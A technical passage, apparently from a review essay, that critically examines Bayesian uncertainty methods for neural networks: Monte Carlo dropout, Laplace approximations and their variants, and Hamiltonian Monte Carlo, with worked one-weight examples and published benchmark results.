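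The argument depends on the approximation of the KL divergence. Under $q$, each weight can take only two values, and the Gaussian prior gives any two exact values a probability of zero, so the KL divergence between $q$ and the prior is infinite. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani avoid the infinity by replacing each of the two values with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$. They approximate the divergence for wide layers and then shrink $\sigma$ to about $10^{-33}$, small enough for a computer to treat the Gaussian as a single point. The logarithm of $\sigma$ is then about −76, but it does not depend on the $m_k$, so they drop it along with the other constants.

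Dropping the constant does not move the optimum, so it is harmless for training, but it matters a great deal for premise 1. The constant is roughly 76 nats per weight, and it grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, the value dropout uses. The log evidence equals the lower bound plus the divergence from the posterior, so a lower bound of minus infinity means an infinite divergence. This holds for every choice of $m_k$, so training selects one member of a family whose members are all infinitely far from the exact posterior, as measured by the divergence that variational inference minimizes.

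Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes*, made this criticism formally, arguing that the objective is ill-defined because the approximating distribution is singular relative to the true posterior. They raised a separate problem with variational Gaussian dropout, a related method that multiplies weights by Gaussian noise. Its prior has a density proportional to $1/|w|$, which favours no order of magnitude over another. This density integrates to infinity, and so does its product with the likelihood, because the likelihood normally stays positive as $w$ approaches zero. The method therefore has no proper posterior to approximate. They concluded that the problems with this prior generally cannot be fixed. Ordinary dropout with a Gaussian prior does have a proper posterior, so only the first criticism applies to it.

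### One weight and more data

An ill-defined objective could still produce useful samples. A model with one weight shows what the samples look like. Let the prediction be $wx$, and let dropout remove the input with probability $p$ and otherwise divide it by $1-p$. The prediction is then $wx/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and zero with probability $p$. Its mean is $wx$, and its variance is

$$(1-p)\left(\frac{wx}{1-p}\right)^2 - (wx)^2 = w^2 x^2\, \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

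The number of observations does not appear in this formula, so data can affect the variance only by changing $w$. Once $w$ has converged, further observations leave the variance unchanged, whereas usable epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate.

Some numbers make the failure concrete. Suppose that the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, the dropout rate is 0.1, and all $N$ observations are at $x = 1$, with an average outcome of 2. The exact posterior for the weight is a Gaussian with mean $2N/(N+1)$ and variance $1/(N+1)$. Minimising the dropout objective, with weight decay as in the derivation, makes the surviving weight $w/(1-p)$ exactly equal to that posterior mean. The dropout variance at $x = 1$ is then $0.09 \times (2N/(N+1))^2$:

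| Observations | Exact epistemic variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.36 |

The dropout variance moves in the wrong direction. It is zero before any data, because weight decay alone sets the weight to zero, and it rises as the data pull the weight away from zero. The shape of the distribution is also wrong. The exact posterior here has one peak, while $q$ has a second peak at zero that comes from dropout itself. Gal and Ghahramani describe $q$ as highly multimodal, but in this case that is not an advantage over a single Gaussian.

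Osband raised the objection in a 2016 paper on "the dangers of dropout". Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later stated as a lemma that, for any network architecture and any loss, duplicating every example in the data set leaves the optimal dropout distribution unchanged. An agent that relies on dropout therefore cannot distinguish seeing evidence once from seeing it a thousand times. The lemma assumes that weight decay stays fixed relative to the average loss. In the variational derivation, weight decay shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, which is why the dropout variance in the table changes at all.

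A large network, unlike a single weight, can spread a signal over many units, which reduces the variance by an amount that depends on the network's size. Gal and Ghahramani trained deep tanh networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The higher rate gave more uncertainty early in training, but by the end the two were almost indistinguishable. The weights can therefore compensate for the dropout rate in this case, which is some evidence that the rate does not determine the uncertainty, though the experiment did not vary the amount of data.

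Another of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments seems to fit Osband's objection much better. A simulated agent had to collect rewards in a small two-dimensional world. One version chose each action from a single random dropout pass, so that its uncertainty led it to explore. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while a version that explored by occasionally acting at random took 175. But after about 1,000 batches the dropout agent seemed to stop improving. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the agent still sampling random moves while the other was only exploiting what it had learned.

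They say in the appendix that dropout is not calibrated and that its uncertainty can have a different scale on different data sets, so they suggest comparing each value with those on the training data. A standard deviation of 5 is unusually high if nearly all the training points have values between 0.2 and 2, but not if most are between 10 and 15. This comparison can help rank inputs by novelty, though dropout with one hidden layer has the same limit on uncertainty between clusters that Foong and colleagues proved for mean-field inference. It does not help with the third test, because multiplying all the uncertainties by the same factor does not change their ranking.

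### Learning the dropout rate

The obvious reply is to learn the dropout rate $p$ instead of fixing it. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept much of the objection. They write that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and that it cannot shrink them to zero and still fit the data. They call this a degeneracy and propose learning each layer's rate by gradient descent along with the weights.

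For this, the objective has to include a part of the KL divergence that one can ignore when $p$ is fixed. For a layer with $K$ units it is

$$-K\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the choice between dropping a unit and keeping it. Minimising this term pushes $p$ towards 0.5. The training loss usually pushes $p$ towards zero, and more strongly as data accumulate. One technical obstacle remains, which is that an on-off choice has no useful gradient with respect to $p$. Concrete Dropout therefore replaces it with a number between 0 and 1,

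$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The value $\tilde z$ is the fraction of the unit's output to remove. When $t$ is small, it is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it still varies smoothly with $p$.

In the one-weight example, the learned rate does fall with data, but much too fast. The optimum is

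$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2N^2/(N+1)}}.$$

After one observation, the rate is 0.27 and the variance is 0.20, compared with an exact variance of 0.5. After ten observations, the rate is about 1 in 80 million and the variance is $4 \times 10^{-8}$, while the exact variance is still 0.091. This again happens because $q$ allows only two values. Ten observations that average 2 practically rule out a weight of zero, so $q$ puts nearly all its probability on 1.82 and cannot represent uncertainty about whether the weight is 1.6 or 2.0.

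In a wide network, the learned dropout rate can instead fall too slowly. Gal, Hron and Kendall fitted networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to noisy points on the straight line $y = 2x + 8$. As the data set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value, which is an improvement over a fixed rate. But the learned rates started near 0.5 and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 at 10,000 points, although in theory they should go to zero with unlimited data. One likely reason is the entropy term, which is proportional to the number of units and so pushes the rates towards 0.5 more strongly in a larger model. On several standard regression data sets, by contrast, the rate for the input layer dropped to essentially zero, as it does in the one-weight example.

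Concrete Dropout thus answers the objection that the variance cannot respond to data, but it does not ensure that the variance responds by the right amount. Osband and colleagues similarly write in a footnote that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation asymptotically, but comes with no guarantee about how fast the approximation converges or how far it is from exact inference.

### Why the method remains in use

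Monte Carlo dropout is easy to adopt because, unlike a mean-field Gaussian, it needs no new training or extra parameters. The forward passes can run in parallel, and Gal and Ghahramani found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and the uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still lists it among the five core families of methods, and also includes a variant that applies dropout only at the last layer.

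Gal and Ghahramani also tested its predictions on ten regression data sets, and dropout had a higher average log-likelihood on all ten than Graves's variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. The results for Boston house prices suggest that random weights were only part of the reason. Dropout scored −2.46, compared with −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for Graves's method. But the same network with a dropout rate of zero, and hence no epistemic uncertainty, scored −2.59, so it kept most of its lead over Graves's method without dropout. Gal and Ghahramani had also chosen the noise level $\tau$ to maximise the log-likelihood on held-out data, which would help any method on familiar inputs.

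More recent evidence shows the same pattern of good results on familiar data and unreliable ones elsewhere. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods on three synthetic classification problems with known class probabilities. Four of the methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, used neural networks. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four neural methods consistently signalled a lack of evidence on novel inputs. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from these three synthetic problems.

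They also explain why good calibration is such weak evidence of reliable uncertainty on novel inputs. Suppose a region of the input space contains a single training example, which belongs to class 1. An estimator that matches observed frequencies gives class 1 a probability of 1 with zero variance. A Bayesian with a flat prior on the class probability would estimate 2/3, with a variance of 0.056. In regions with thousands of examples the two estimates nearly coincide, and those regions dominate any average over a test set. A dropout rate chosen for its score on held-out familiar data can therefore look well calibrated and still fail to produce high uncertainty where data are scarce.

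## The Laplace approximation

Like Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation turns an ordinary trained network into an approximate posterior. It does not need dropout, and it takes its variances from the shape of the loss around the solution, so they respond to the amount of data. MacKay's 1992 framework relied on it. It has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual to find the MAP solution $\hat w$.
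2. Compute the curvature of the loss at $\hat w$, meaning the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(w \mid D)$, known as the Hessian.
3. Invert this matrix to get a covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
4. Treat the Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\Sigma$ as the posterior, and average the predictions over it.

Near a minimum, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic, and a density whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian. The Gaussian's variance is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it rises steeply, because there a small change in the weights makes the data much less probable.

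The Laplace approximation gives the correct variance in the one-weight example where dropout failed. The prior contributes 1 to the curvature and each of the $N$ observations adds another 1, so the variance is $1/(N+1)$. The method is exact here because linear regression with Gaussian noise has a quadratic loss. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the curvature at one point does not describe the loss further away.

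### Making the curvature affordable

Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so the Hessian of a real network often has negative curvature in some directions and gives no valid covariance. Practitioners usually replace it with the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix:

$$G = \sum_i J(x_i)^\top H(x_i)\, J(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, $H(x)$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, and $\lambda$ is the prior precision. The GGN matrix omits the part of the Hessian that contains the outputs' second derivatives with respect to the weights. The resulting matrix is positive semidefinite, and adding $\lambda$ to its diagonal makes it invertible.

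For a binary classifier, $H(x) = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. If the gradients are similar, 1,000 images with $p = 0.999$ add about as much curvature as four with $p = 0.5$. The choice of prior can therefore determine much of the variance when a classifier fits its training data very confidently.

The other obstacle is size, since the matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, and the cost of sampling from the full Gaussian grows with the cube of their number. The usual shortcuts keep only part of the matrix:

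- The diagonal version ignores all correlations. In the regression with two weights it gives the same result as mean-field inference.
- The Kronecker-factored version approximates each layer's block by a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a block with a trillion entries, but the two factors have only two million between them. Correlations between layers are lost.
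- The last-layer version treats all earlier layers as fixed and puts a Gaussian only on the final weights.

A further simplification changes the prediction instead of the covariance, by replacing the network with its linear approximation in the weights at the solution, $f(x, \hat w) + J(x)(w - \hat w)$. The outputs of this linearised network are Gaussian with variance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, which can be computed without sampling weights. Daxberger and colleagues (2021) collected these variants in a software library in *Laplace Redux*, and researchers have since applied the method to language-model adapters and robot policies.

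### Confidence far from the data

In 2019 Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data. Scaling up almost any input drives the probability of some class toward 1. This happens because a ReLU network is linear in its input far enough out in any fixed direction, so its logit (the number that the logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns into a probability) grows in proportion to the distance.

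Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this in binary classifiers. Their proof uses a standard approximation to the model average. If the logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the confidence is about

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right).$$

Far from the data, the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so the fraction levels off and the confidence stays below 1. The formula also preserves the sign of $m$, so the network's predicted classes and accuracy stay the same.

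Suppose that the mean logit at distance $d$ is $3d$ and its standard deviation is $2d$. As $d$ grows, the fraction tends to $3/(2\sqrt{\pi/8}) = 2.39$ and the confidence to about 0.92, or 0.93 without the probit approximation. The MAP solution's confidence would tend to 1. But the Laplace confidence is 0.87 at $d = 1$, so it still rises as the input becomes less familiar. Few users would take 0.92 as a warning.

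The guaranteed limit can be much weaker than that. For a last-layer Gaussian, Kristiadi and colleagues bound the confidence at infinity by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \hat w \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi s/8}}\right),$$

where $\hat w$ now stands for the last layer's weights and $s$ is the smallest variance in any direction. If the weights have length 5 and $s$ is 0.01, the fraction is 80 and the bound is indistinguishable from 1. The theorem removes certainty at infinity, but it does not guarantee a useful warning there, let alone near the data.

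The experiments show the same contrast between remote and nearby inputs. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues tested noise images with all pixel values multiplied by 100. The ordinary network was 98.9% confident about them, and using its confidence to distinguish them from real images gave an AUROC of only 0.113. A last-layer Laplace approximation lowered the confidence to 50.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.995. However, the team had chosen the prior variance partly to give low confidence on unscaled noise images, so the method was already tuned in part for this kind of input.

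The Laplace approximation helped little on natural images unlike the training data. For networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.958 for the ordinary network, 0.964 for last-layer Laplace and 0.948 for the Kronecker-factored version. The theorem does not cover more than two classes, and with a network trained on handwritten digits, last-layer Laplace failed even on noise far from the training data, remaining 99.9% confident with an AUROC of 0.096. The Kronecker-factored version reached 0.973 on the same noise, but it is much slower. It took 151 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 for last-layer Laplace and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

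### Why samples from the Gaussian underfit

Once the Gaussian is computed, one can put sampled weights into either the original network or the linearised one. Using the original network, which is called sampled Laplace, avoids the extra approximation of linearising but often fits even the training data badly. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) traces the poor fit to the many weight settings that express the same function.

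Consider a network that predicts $w_1 w_2 x$. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose the prior and noise variances are 1, and a large number $N$ of observations at $x = 1$ have an average outcome of 1. The MAP solution is close to (1, 1), and the exact posterior lies along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, where every pair of weights predicts 1 at $x = 1$.

A Gaussian cannot follow this curve. At (1, 1) the curve has direction (1, −1), in which the GGN matrix has no curvature, so the variance in that direction stays at the prior value of 1 however large $N$ is. A sample at distance $u$ along this direction has weights $(1 + u/\sqrt2,\; 1 - u/\sqrt2)$ and predicts $1 - u^2/2$ at $x = 1$. Since $u^2$ averages 1, the average prediction is 0.5, half the correct value, and more data does not correct this. The linearised network predicts $1 + (w_1 - 1) + (w_2 - 1)$,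 in which the two changes cancel. Its average prediction stays at 1, with a variance of about $1/N$.

The GGN covariance is the covariance of a posterior for the linearised network. The weights of that network can move freely in some directions, called flat directions, without changing any training prediction. In the original network, only very small steps in these directions leave the training predictions almost unchanged. A network with far more weights than training outputs has many flat directions. Adding training data to a network of fixed size leaves fewer of them, and when Roy and colleagues did this, sampled Laplace underfitted less.

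Their repair, Laplace diffusion, replaces the single long jump from $\hat w$ with a random walk of short steps. The walk recomputes the GGN matrix after each step and moves only in directions that change the training predictions. Linearised Laplace corresponds to a walk with one step. The novel inputs in these results are pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) for the network trained on digits (MNIST), and house numbers for the one trained on CIFAR-10:

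| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Reported calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sampled Laplace | 0.146 | 0.589 | 0.443 | 0.500 |
| MNIST | Linearised Laplace | 0.926 | 0.968 | 0.251 | 0.758 |
| MNIST | Laplace diffusion | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.137 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled Laplace | 0.717 | 0.843 | 0.221 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linearised Laplace | 0.863 | 0.951 | 0.337 | 0.854 |
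| CIFAR-10 | Laplace diffusion | 0.905 | 0.952 | 0.259 | 0.862 |

On digit classification, sampled Laplace is barely better than guessing at random among ten classes. It does less badly on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a very narrow prior there to get meaningful samples.

The reported calibration errors can't be expected calibration errors in the usual sense. In any bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the sum of the error rate and one minus the confidence. For Laplace diffusion on MNIST, these two terms average 0.013 and 0.012, so the calibration error could be at most 0.025, but the reported value is 0.137. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy is more reliable, and by that measure Laplace diffusion is the best of the three methods on both data sets.

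However, avoiding the flat directions can hide uncertainty about novel inputs. In the regression with two weights, where every training input is (1, 1) or its negative, a walk of this kind would change only the sum of the weights, so its predictions at the novel input (1, −1) would have zero variance. The high AUROCs suggest that image classifiers are usually far from this extreme, but the method does not rule it out.

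### The kernel-projected posterior

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, do the opposite and keep only the flat directions. These form the null space, or kernel, of the GGN matrix. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto all the other directions, their posterior is

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat w,\; \tfrac{1}{\lambda}(I - \Pi)\right).$$

In the linearised network, every sample from this distribution makes exactly the same training predictions as the MAP solution, so it cannot underfit. At a new input the variance is positive unless the gradients there are combinations of gradients at the training inputs. The regression with two weights shows what the projection keeps and what it discards:

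| Method | Variance at (1, 1), familiar | Variance at (1, −1), novel |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior and full Laplace | 0.095 | 2 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Kernel-projected posterior | 0 | 2 |

The null space of a large network has too many dimensions to store. Miani and colleagues instead draw a random change to the weights and remove the part that would alter the predictions for one batch of training data, then repeat this for the next batch. Each removal can partly undo the earlier ones, but repeated passes through the batches converge to a change that leaves all the training predictions unchanged. One pass takes about as much compute as one epoch of training.

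For novelty detection they compared the variance of the logits under each posterior with the ordinary network's confidence:

| Trained on, tested against | Ordinary confidence | Diagonal Laplace | Last-layer Laplace | Kernel-projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.768 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.811 | 0.881 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.960 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.960 |

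The projection always beats the low-compute Laplace variants, but it clearly beats ordinary confidence only for the network trained on clothing. Much of its advantage seems to come from keeping correlations between weights. In one test, the training set of face photographs left out bald people, and the projected posterior detected them with an AUROC of 0.81. Linearised Laplace with a low-rank covariance, which also keeps correlations, reached 0.80, while the diagonal version reached 0.54 and a deep ensemble 0.71.

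On familiar data, the projected posterior has the same accuracy and calibration as the MAP solution by design, so it does not correct a network's overconfidence on ordinary test images. A looser variant holds only the loss on each training example fixed, which makes the method practical for networks with many outputs. On ImageNet, with a network of 28 million weights, this variant lowered the calibration error from 0.136 to 0.107, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6%. The AUROC for photographs of places rose only from 0.751 to 0.756.

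Miani and colleagues also report that the looser variant improves calibration on small data sets, but their results on the digits data set contradict this. The variant's mean confidence there was 81.3% and its accuracy was 94.9%, so its expected calibration error must be at least 0.136. The MAP solution had a mean confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 97.7%, so its error was at most 0.042.

*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) presents a related method that needs no sampling. It measures how much of the gradient at a new input lies outside the main directions of the training gradients. Random projections compress these directions, so the memory needed to store them grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. On a classifier trained on clothing images, with storage for about three copies of the network, the method detected digits as unfamiliar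 inputs with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.80 for low-rank linearised Laplace.

Other results were below chance. A small network trained on digits had an AUROC of 0.26 on clothing, although diagonal Laplace reached 0.94 on the same task. In an ImageNet network with 200 million weights, the AUROC for object types left out of training ranged from 0.83 for volcanoes to 0.37 for odometers. The network was therefore usually less uncertain about odometers than about familiar objects. One possible cause is that the score also depends on the gradient's length, so an input with a short gradient gets a low score however unfamiliar the gradient's direction is.

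The projected posterior also cannot represent gradual learning. In the one-weight example, the exact variance falls with each observation, but the projected variance drops from 1 to zero at the first, as if that observation contained no noise. Miani and colleagues restrict their claims to low-noise data, such as clean images, and call the noisy case unresolved. VIKING, a 2025 method, relaxes the all-or-nothing choice by learning one variance for the null space and another for the remaining directions. It outperformed IVON with the same memory but was notably slower.

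### One Gaussian around one solution

All these repairs start from a single trained solution and explore its surroundings, so they can miss other solutions that fit the data equally well. Take a model with one weight, $w$, that predicts $w^2 x_1 + w x_2$, with prior and noise variances of 1. Suppose all 100 training inputs are (1, 0) and the outcomes average 1. The data fix $w^2$ near 1 but carry no information about the sign of $w$, so the exact posterior has two equal peaks, near 1 and −1.

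At the novel input (0, 1) the prediction is $w$ itself. Half of the posterior predicts about 1 and the other half about −1, so the epistemic variance is about 1. Training finds one of the peaks, say the one near 1. The curvature there is about 400, so the Laplace approximation predicts 1 with a variance of 0.0025. The linearised network gives the same answer, and the kernel-projected posterior gives a variance of zero, because one weight with a non-zero gradient leaves no flat direction. A more accurate Hessian would not help, because the second peak has no effect on the curvature at the first, and more data would only narrow the Gaussian. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the separate peaks of a real network's posterior make different predictions, and finding that out requires a method that can reach more than one peak.

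## Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the near-exact posterior

Sampling methods generate a long sequence of weight settings, called a chain, in which each setting depends on the one before. They do not assume that the posterior is Gaussian or has any other simple shape. The rules for choosing the next setting ensure that the chain eventually visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average prediction along the chain approaches the model average. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the standard sampling method for neural networks. Physicists introduced it in 1987, and Neal brought it to neural networks in the 1990s. It needs far too much computation for ordinary use, but researchers can use it as a reference to test premise 1 for methods that need less.

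### How the sampler works

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the potential energy

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

which is the regularised training loss, so probable weights lie in the valleys. The unknown evidence would only raise or lower the whole landscape, so the method never needs it. The particle also has a momentum $r$, with one component per weight, and a kinetic energy of $\lVert r \rVert^2/2$. Each iteration has three steps:

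1. Draw a fresh momentum from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the particle through many small steps of size $\alpha$. Each of these, known as a leapfrog step, updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step and the momentum by another half:
$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla U(w).$$
3. Compare the total energy $H = U(w) + \lVert r \rVert^2/2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise record the old weights again.

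A real particle would conserve its total energy, so the third step corrects only for the error from moving in finite steps. For a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, starting at $w = 0$ with momentum 1, a leapfrog step of size 0.5 raises the energy from 0.500 to 0.508, and the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.99. A step of size 1.5 raises the energy to 1.133, and the acceptance probability falls to 0.53.

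The acceptance rule makes the method exact in the limit of infinitely many iterations. Leapfrog steps are reversible, since the same steps with the momentum flipped lead back to the start, and they preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta. Together with the acceptance rule, these properties mean that if the chain's position already follows the posterior, equal probability flows in each direction between any two regions. The position therefore still follows the posterior after the next iteration, and a chain that can reach every region converges to the posterior from any starting point.

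However, convergence can take impossibly long. The model that predicts $w^2 x_1 + w x_2$ had two equal posterior peaks, near 1 and −1, after 100 observations at (1, 0). The potential energy at $w = 0$, between the peaks, is 49.5 units higher than at the peaks themselves. A particle with a random momentum has enough energy to cross less than once in $10^{21}$ iterations. In theory HMC samples both peaks equally, but in practice any chain will stay near the peak where it started.

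### Why mini-batches introduce bias

Every leapfrog step needs the gradient over the whole training set, and so does every accept-or-reject decision. Ordinary training avoids this cost by estimating the gradient from a small random batch. The best-known sampler to do the same is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise $z$ to each training step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma\, \hat g + \sqrt{2\gamma}\; z.$$

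Here $\hat g$ is the batch's estimate of $\nabla U(w)$ and $\gamma$ is the step size. The added noise is meant to spread the weights out to match the posterior, but the batch gradient is also noisy, and SGLD has no accept-or-reject step to correct for that.

The usual practice is to make $\gamma$ inversely proportional to the number of observations $N$. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved that SGLD then never approaches the posterior as $N$ grows and instead behaves like plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A model with one weight shows why. Let the prior and noise variances be 1, put all observations at $x = 1$, and use batches of 100 with $\gamma = 0.1/N$. The long-run variances of the weight are:

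| Observations | Exact posterior | SGLD | SGD, no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.00053 |
| 100,000 | 0.000010 | 0.00054 | 0.00053 |

With 100,000 observations, SGLD overstates the variance by a factor of 54, and nearly all of that variance comes from the random choice of batches. More data would hardly reduce the variance, so SGLD fails the third test of usable uncertainty for much the same reason as dropout with a fixed rate. Using the full data set at every step would bring the variance to within about 5% of the exact value.

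Brosse and colleagues assumed a landscape with a single valley, which neural networks do not have, but there is no reason to expect the noise to do less harm in a more complicated landscape. SGLD converges if the step size shrinks towards zero during the run, but slowly. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives a bound on the mean squared error after $n$ steps of constant size $\delta$ that is proportional to $\delta^2 + 1/(n\delta)$, where the first term is bias and the second is variance. With the best choice of $\delta$, the typical error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps. With independent samples from the posterior, the same reduction would take only 100 times as many samples.

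Mini-batches also make HMC itself less effective. HMC's advantage over a random walk is that one long trajectory carries the particle far from where it started. Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argued that subsampling the data destroys this coherent motion, and that no general scheme can preserve it while still reducing computation.

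### The 2021 experiment

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC with the whole training set on modern networks to find out what less computationally demanding methods were approximating. They spread the computation over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their main image experiment used ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier with roughly 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10.

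They adapted the network to give it a well-defined, smooth posterior. With batch normalisation, the prediction for one training image depends on the others in its batch, so they replaced it with a layer that treats each image separately. They also replaced ReLUs with a smooth activation function, which raised the acceptance rate, and left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images, because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood.

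Izmailov and colleagues based the length of each trajectory on a calculation for Gaussians. If the posterior were a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a particle travelling for time $\pi\sigma/2$ would make a quarter turn, and its new position would depend only on its initial momentum. Since that momentum was random, the new position would be independent of the old one. They argued that in a large network the prior mostly sets the scale of the posterior, so they used the prior's standard deviation as $\sigma$. With a prior variance of 1/5, the time is 0.70248, and at a step size of $10^{-5}$ each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps.

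Larger steps would have required less computation but been less accurate. In a test with four step sizes, Izmailov and colleagues found an average acceptance probability of 72% at a step size of $10^{-5}$, 22% at $10^{-4}$ and 12.5% at $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Shorter trajectories also gave lower accuracy.

The full run had three chains of 290 iterations each, including 50 discarded at the start of each chain. Each iteration took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step passes over all the training data once. The total was therefore 70,248 × 290 × 3, or about 61 million epochs, compared with a few hundred for an ordinary training run.

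The comparison included SGD, mean-field variational inference, SGLD, a mini-batch version of HMC with a cyclical step size, and a deep ensemble, which here meant the averaged predictions of 50 networks trained separately from different random starts. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower is better. The row for HMC compares one chain with the other two combined:

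| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Mini-batch HMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

HMC was the most accurate method by a small margin, and combining its three chains raised accuracy to slightly over 90%. Its expected calibration error was still around 0.04 to 0.06, so even on familiar images, a close approximation to this posterior was not perfectly calibrated. HMC's advantage over ordinary training depends on omitting data augmentation. With augmentation, the original ResNet-20 reached about 91% using SGD alone.

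The agreement figures are the most direct evidence on premise 1 for a network of this size. A second run of HMC would disagree with the first on about 6% of images, so nobody could expect a method that uses less compute to do much better. The mini-batch samplers came closest to HMC despite their bias. The ensemble disagreed with HMC on 8.5% of images and mean-field variational inference on 11.2%, even though, of these two, only the variational method was designed to approximate a posterior. But these are predictions on familiar images, and a comparison of this kind would have missed the error that mean-field inference made at the novel input in the two-weight regression.

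### Did the chains reach the posterior?

All these comparisons rely on the three chains having sampled something close to the exact posterior. The NeurIPS 2021 competition that IVON's predecessor entered also took its reference predictions from HMC, so it relied on the same assumption. Nobody can compute the exact posterior to check, so statisticians compare the chains with one another. The standard diagnostic, $\hat R$, is roughly the variance of the pooled samples divided by the average variance within one chain. It is close to 1 if the chains have explored the same region and larger if they are stuck in different places, because pooling them then increases the variance.

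Izmailov and colleagues calculated $\hat R$ for every predicted probability on the test set and for every weight. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a second network classified as positive or negative. Most weights also had small values, but the CIFAR-10 histogram of $\hat R$ extends to about 60 for the weights, compared with about 4 for the predictions. In an early version of the paper, Izmailov and colleagues wrote that the chains were sampling from "quite different metastable distributions in weight space".

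Even the result for predictions is weaker than it sounds. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ten classes, so 9% means that about 9,000 probabilities failed the check. Participants in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for the statistics software Stan, pointed out that 1.1 is a lenient threshold and that 1.01 is now recommended. One added that $\hat R$ is noisy when chains are short, so a few high values would be normal even after convergence, but judged that the overall pattern indicated non-convergence.

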